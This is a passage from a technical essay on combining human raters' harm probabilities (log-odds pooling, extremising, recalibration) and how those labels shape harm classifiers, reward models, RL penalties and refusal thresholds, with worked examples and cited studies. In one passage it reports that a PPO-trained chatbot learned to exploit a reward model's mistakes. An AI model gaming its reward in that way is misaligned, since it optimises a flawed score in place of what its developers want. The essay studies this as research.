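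This reply answers the statistical side of the objection, but choosing the target is still a value judgment. Recalibrating to a panel makes the labels as severe as that panel, and a different panel could give a different offset. Sachdeva and Boudol raise much the same question about language models when they ask who sets the measurement scale. A developer can at least keep the original ratings with an identifier for each rater, and record how far each group of raters differs from the panel. If one group consistently sees harm that the panel doesn't, the people who wrote the policy should look at those cases before anyone subtracts the difference.

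## What the pooled labels do to the reward model

After pooling and correcting the raters' probabilities, a developer trains a classifier or a reward model on them. Training can also pool labels unintentionally, because the model outputs one number for each answer even when the labels for that answer differ. With the usual loss, that number is the average of the probabilities.

### Cross-entropy averages probabilities

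The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is log loss extended to soft labels. If the label is y and the classifier's probability is q,

loss = −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q)

For a fixed q, the loss is a straight line in y, so the average loss over several labels equals the loss on their average. If a developer enters the tea answer five times, once with each rater's probability, the total loss is lowest at the plain average, q = 0.35, rather than at the log-odds pool of 0.28.

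Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove the corresponding result for votes. Training on one vote drawn at random has the same expected loss and gradient as training on the vote share. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove it for graded preference labels, which can take any value from 0 to 1. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a language model learns to state its probability in words, either from the mean of several people's votes or from single votes, with a reward based on the Brier score or log loss. Here too, both scores are best on average when the model states the mean.

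A developer who trains with cross-entropy must therefore pool in log-odds beforehand, which is impossible with only one rating per answer. Suppose a collection contains many similar answers with h = 0.10, each rated once, half by raters with an offset of +1.5 and half by raters with an offset of −1.5. The classifier learns 18%, however many answers there are. If the offsets are known, the developer can avoid this by correcting each rater's log-odds before training.

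Another option is a loss that averages log-odds. If z is the classifier's output before the sigmoid, squared error on log-odds is

loss = (z − ln(y/(1 − y)))²

For an answer with several labels, this loss is lowest when z is the mean of their log-odds, so a developer can enter each rater's label separately. The developer still needs to clip the labels, because a single 0 or 1 makes the loss infinite. Errors near zero also add a lot to the loss, and mistaking 1% for 0.1% adds as much as mistaking 50% for 91%.

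A more serious problem is that a classifier also averages over answers it can't tell apart. Suppose it can't distinguish two equally common kinds of answer, one with h = 0.02 and the other with h = 0.40. Cross-entropy trains the classifier to predict 21%, which is the overall rate of harm, while squared error on log-odds trains it to predict 10%. Averaging log-odds can cancel the biases of different raters, but averaging across different answers should be done in probabilities. The developer can pool each answer's ratings in log-odds and then train on the pooled probabilities with cross-entropy.

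Liu and colleagues assume that the labels people give average out to the true probability, which they call the wisdom of the crowd. Raters with offsets of +1.5 and −1.5 would violate this assumption, because their offsets cancel out in log-odds but not in probability. To make graded labels more meaningful, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

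Their experiment shows how much finer labels can help when the assumption holds. They treated a large reward model's probabilities as the truth and generated coarser labels that matched them on average. A small Llama model trained on yes/no labels chose the better answer in 76.7% of pairs from a separate benchmark. Accuracy rose to 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. On new pairs from the original collection, exact probabilities raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. Because the labels were unbiased by construction, the experiment measures the benefit of reducing noise but not the harm from bias.

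### The same expected loss can give different models

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested three kinds of label on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures, each categorised by many people. They trained a network on four-fifths of the pictures, compared its probabilities with people's choices on the rest, and averaged the results over ten training runs.

| Training label | Log loss | Calibration error | Accuracy |
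|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.728 | 7.0% | 85.7% |
| Vote share | 0.510 | 1.9% | 86.9% |
| One vote, drawn again for each pass through the data | 0.505 | 1.9% | 87.0% |

Vote shares greatly improved the network's probabilities but barely changed its accuracy. Random votes did as well as vote shares, as the theory predicts.

The two methods gave different results when there were fewer votes per picture. With only five, drawing a new label on each pass gave a log loss of 0.560, compared with 0.586 for training on the share of those five votes. Single votes beat vote shares in all twelve comparisons, which covered three ways of choosing the vote and four numbers of votes per picture. Each comparison had only five training runs, so the evidence is modest.

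How often the label changed mattered more. Drawing a new label on every pass gave a log loss of 0.503, but keeping each label for 50 passes raised it to 0.669. A network can memorise a fixed label instead of averaging it with the labels of similar pictures. A harm dataset with one fixed vote per answer may have the same problem, even though its expected loss is the same as with vote shares.

Random labels also work with a log-odds pool. If the training software accepts only hard labels, the developer can label the tea answer "harmful" with probability 0.28 on each pass.

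### Which preferences one reward can represent

A reward model has to fit every comparison between answers with one score per answer. Log-odds pooling produces preferences that allow this, provided each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model. Let uᵢ(A) be the score rater i gives answer A. The rater's log-odds of preferring A to B are uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B), so the pooled log-odds are

Σ wᵢ(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)) = ū(A) − ū(B)

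where ū is the weighted mean score. A reward model that returns ū fits every pooled comparison exactly.

Averaged probabilities generally have no such reward. In this example, three raters score three answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second rater | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Third rater | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean score | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The raters' probabilities that A is better than B are 88%, 2% and 88%, which average 59%. The averages for B over C and for C over A are also 59%. No set of scores can match these averaged preferences, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. Log-odds pooling gives 50% for each pair, which equal scores represent exactly.

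Even without a cycle, the averages can fail to match any set of rewards. Suppose one rater puts A 4 points above B and B 4 points above C, while another is indifferent between all three. Their average probabilities imply a reward gap of 1.05 between A and B, and the same between B and C. The gap between A and C should then be 2.10, but the averages imply 1.10.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study reward models trained on the average of raters' probabilities, assuming that each rater follows Bradley-Terry. The model's avoidable loss then has two parts, one from answers the model can't distinguish and the other from preferences that no reward can fit. A model that distinguishes more answers reduces the first part but may expose more cycles in the preferences, which increases the second. The paper reports this pattern in simulated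 data and in people's preferences about jokes and sushi, where the total loss was often lowest for a model of intermediate detail.

Log-odds pooling removes the second part entirely if every rater follows Bradley-Terry and the model can tell all the answers apart. But the pooled labels are still wrong for a developer who wants to know how often a randomly chosen rater would prefer A to B. That figure is 59%, and the pooled label is 50%.

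The result also requires the same raters, with the same weights, to judge every pair. If the first rater compares A with B, the second compares B with C and the third compares C with A, each prefers the first answer in the pair by 2 points, so the preferences again form a cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A. For preferences, it is better to have one group compare all the answers to a prompt, and a new group for the next prompt, than to assign new raters to each item.

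### Raters with larger scores count for more

Because the pooled reward is a mean of scores, a rater whose scores vary more has more influence. If two raters each give a 27% probability that A is better and a third gives 98%, log-odds pooling gives A 65%, while averaging the probabilities gives 51%.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, describe two coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. The researchers trained a single model on both people's choices without recording who made each one. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person wanted.

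Log-odds pooling would not produce a fair compromise either. On the example's temperature scale, the first person's favourite is −2.5 and the second's is +2.5, but the first person's scores fall 16 times as fast with distance from the favourite. With equal weights, the mean score is highest at about −2.2, so the second person would get nearly iced coffee because the first is more particular about temperature.

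A fussy rater may deserve extra influence if the fussiness reflects how much a bad answer would hurt someone. But large log-odds may also come from a habit of choosing probabilities near 0 and 1, and as Whitfill and Slocum pointed out, a consistent preference isn't necessarily important. A developer can rescale each rater's log-odds to the same spread before pooling, which removes the effect of that habit but also discards any real differences in how much people care.

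To represent a divided population, the developer can instead train several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted group of reward models as pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of answers, the share of models preferring one matches the share of people who do. For example, three models with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B can represent a cycle in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

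Halpern and colleagues trained up to eight models on each of four preference datasets, adding one at a time to reduce the remaining error. Two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks a winner, and the gains tapered off at around six. This doesn't show that several models beat one model trained on soft labels, because a model that always picks a winner is a weak baseline. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that always picks A has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can learn to predict 60%. Halpern and colleagues also accept that a shared standard may be reasonable for safety, in which case a single harm classifier would be enough.

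### What extremising does to rewards

When raters compare two answers, 50% is the natural centre for extremising their probabilities. If the developer shows the answers in random order, the first is as likely to be better as the second, so the base rate is 50% no matter how rare harm is.

If a reward model fits its labels exactly, multiplying every label's log-odds by d multiplies every difference in reward by d. With d = 1.73, the answer that tells the user with the cough to see a doctor scores 2.40 above the tea answer instead of 1.39. The ranking stays the same, and so does the result of best-of-n sampling, in which the developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

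Reinforcement learning does respond to the size of the difference. The developer usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original chatbot. As Dumoulin and colleagues explain, the best chatbot under this rule gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability of the answer) × exp(reward/β)

Multiplying the reward by d has the same effect as dividing β by d. If the original chatbot gives the two cough answers equally often and no others, the share of replies that recommend a doctor is:

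| Penalty β | Without extremising | With d = 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99% |

A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that produces the best chatbot may therefore undo the extremising without noticing. Rescaling the rewards to a standard spread before training removes d. Extremising preference labels makes a lasting difference only if the developer fixes β in advance or uses the predicted probabilities themselves.

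Clamping has the opposite effect to extremising. If a developer limits every preference label to between 40% and 60%, a reward model that fits the labels exactly gives the two answers in a pair rewards that differ by at most 0.41. Unlike dividing the log-odds by a constant, clamping also discards information, because labels of 70% and 95% both become 60%.

The equivalence fails when no reward fits the labels exactly. Suppose A beats B with probability 90%, C beats B with 75% and C beats A with 55%. If all three pairs count equally, Bradley-Terry ranks the answers by their total probability of winning, which is 1.35 for A and 1.30 for C. Extremising with d = 2 raises A's total to 1.39 and C's to 1.50, so C now ranks first. Log-odds pooling makes such reversals less likely because a single reward can fit its pooled preferences more closely.

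### Harm scores and refusal thresholds

Extremising harm labels can change the chatbot's choices even when the fit is exact, because the harm score is only part of the reward. Suppose the developer uses

reward = helpfulness score − log-odds of harm

and the tea answer scores 2.5 higher for helpfulness because it is shorter. Its pooled harm probability is 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the answer that recommends a doctor, so it loses 2.0 for harm and still comes out 0.5 ahead. With d = 1.5, it loses 3.0 and falls 0.5 behind. The same thing would happen if the developer gave harm 1.5 times as much weight, which is a more open way of making that decision.

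Subtracting the log-odds of harm also gives equal rewards for very different reductions in harm. Reducing the probability of harm from 1% to 0.01% raises the reward by 4.6 points, as much as reducing it from 99% to 50%. The first change prevents about one harmful answer per hundred answers, and the second prevents about 49. If the developer cares about the expected number of harmful answers, it would make more sense to subtract a penalty proportional to the probability of harm.

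A constant offset in the harm labels doesn't affect the choice between two answers, since it shifts both scores equally. The same is true of the constant that a developer adds by extremising around the base rate instead of 50%. But an offset that varies by topic can change the choice. If raters have an offset of +1 on medical answers and −1 on fiction, a medical reply loses 2 points relative to a story, or 3 after extremising with d = 1.5.

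Even a constant offset matters when the developer uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a system withholds any answer the classifier gives a harm probability above 20%. The table shows the true harm probability above which the system withholds answers, assuming the classifier has learned its labels exactly and the developer extremises around 50%.

| Offset in the labels | Without extremising | With d = 1.5 |
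|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8% | 13% |
| 0 | 20% | 28% |
| −1 | 40% | 52% |

When raters are lenient, extremising makes the system let through answers that are more likely than not to be harmful. When raters are strict, extremising partly compensates for the offset, but only because the threshold is below 50%. Recalibrating the pool removes the offset in both cases.

### Soft and majority labels in reward models

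Tests on real reward models favour soft labels less clearly than the test on pictures did. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Llama models on four datasets in which several people, or in one case ten other reward models, had compared each pair of answers. They used either the vote share or the majority label. These are the results for their smallest model, with one billion parameters, on a separate benchmark called RewardBench:

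| Training data | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority labels | Log loss, vote shares | Log loss, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.72 | 1.28 |

Vote shares gave a better log loss on three datasets, and accuracy was evenly split. Only the two HelpSteer2 models had a log loss below 0.69, the score for always predicting 50%. The others were too confident on unfamiliar answers, and extremised labels would probably have made this worse.

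The largest model, with eight billion parameters, did better on MultiPref with vote shares than with majority labels. Its accuracy was 72.6% compared with 69.0%, and its log loss was 0.58 compared with 0.90. But when it was trained on HelpSteer2, majority labels gave a lower log loss on a second benchmark, at 0.67 compared with 0.73.

Fang and colleagues then used reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small chatbot, and scored the results with a stronger reward model. With best-of-n sampling, vote shares and majority labels worked about equally well. With PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the chatbot trained on the majority-label reward soon got worse because it learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

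This is roughly what one would expect if the rewards differed mainly in size. Majority voting is extremising without limit, and Fang and colleagues found that it produced larger differences in reward. Best-of-n sampling ignores the size of these differences, but in PPO larger differences make the penalty, which was set to 0.02, weaker relative to the reward. A third type of reward model, which predicted a mean and a variance for each answer's reward, also did well in best-of-n sampling and badly in PPO. The comparisons alone couldn't determine the overall scale of its rewards. However, the model trained on majority labels may also have learned different mistakes. Repeating the PPO test with a larger penalty for that model would help separate the two explanations.

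With soft labels, a small difference in reward can mean either that everyone finds two answers about equally good or that people strongly disagree. Fang and colleagues separate these cases by adding rough quality labels for individual answers, which fix the scale of the mean and variance. On MultiPref, this raised the largest mean-and-variance model's RewardBench accuracy from 78.3% to as much as 83.1%. But the quality labels came from other AI models that were already good at the task, so much of the gain may reflect those models' existing ability.

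### An earlier test with soft preferences

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that fitting soft labels more accurately can produce a worse chatbot. The geometric average in the title combines the chatbot's probabilities for two answers, not several raters' odds. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and took its preference probabilities from a language model, PaLM 2-L.

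They compared three ways of using its labels. Ordinary DPO used only which answer was preferred. A "conservative" version fitted the soft labels with cross-entropy. Their own version pushed the answers apart as ordinary DPO does, but less strongly when the label was near 50%. The table shows how often each chatbot's replies beat a reference reply.

| Training method | Harmlessness prompts, against PaLM 2-L | Everyday planning, against GPT-4 |
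|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Soft labels with cross-entropy | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| Soft labels that reduce the force of training | 77.7% | 72.4% |

On the planning task, the conservative version predicted preferences best of the three on average, but wrote by far the worst plans. Furuta and colleagues explain that it learned to reproduce the preference probabilities, while the chatbot was tested on its single most likely reply, which may not have a high reward. A smaller penalty might have narrowed the gap, since it has the same effect as larger differences in reward. PaLM 2-L also judged the replies, so the results may partly reflect that model's biases.

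They asked it about each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities, because language models often favour an answer for its position. Log-odds pooling should work well here. If the true probability is 80% and the first position adds 1 to an answer's log-odds, the two reports are 92% and 60%. Their average is 76%, while pooling in log-odds gives exactly 80%.

### The missing experiment

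A search of recent preprints found no experiment that pools raters' stated harm probabilities in log-odds, extremises the result and trains a reward model on it, though one may exist. The closest work on the first half of this process is by Pavlovic and colleagues, who studied soft labels for pictures of digits. The reward-model studies start from votes or other models' outputs.

A developer could fill the gap with a single set of ratings. Each rater would give a probability of harm, and the developer would use these probabilities to compute majority labels, averaged probabilities, a log-odds pool, an extremised pool and a recalibrated one. The developer would then train the same classifier on each set of labels and compare the log loss on answers that a panel had ruled on. To see the effect on a chatbot, the developer would also have to choose the weight on harm and the KL penalty separately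 for each set. Otherwise the extremised labels might do better or worse only because they made the rewards larger.
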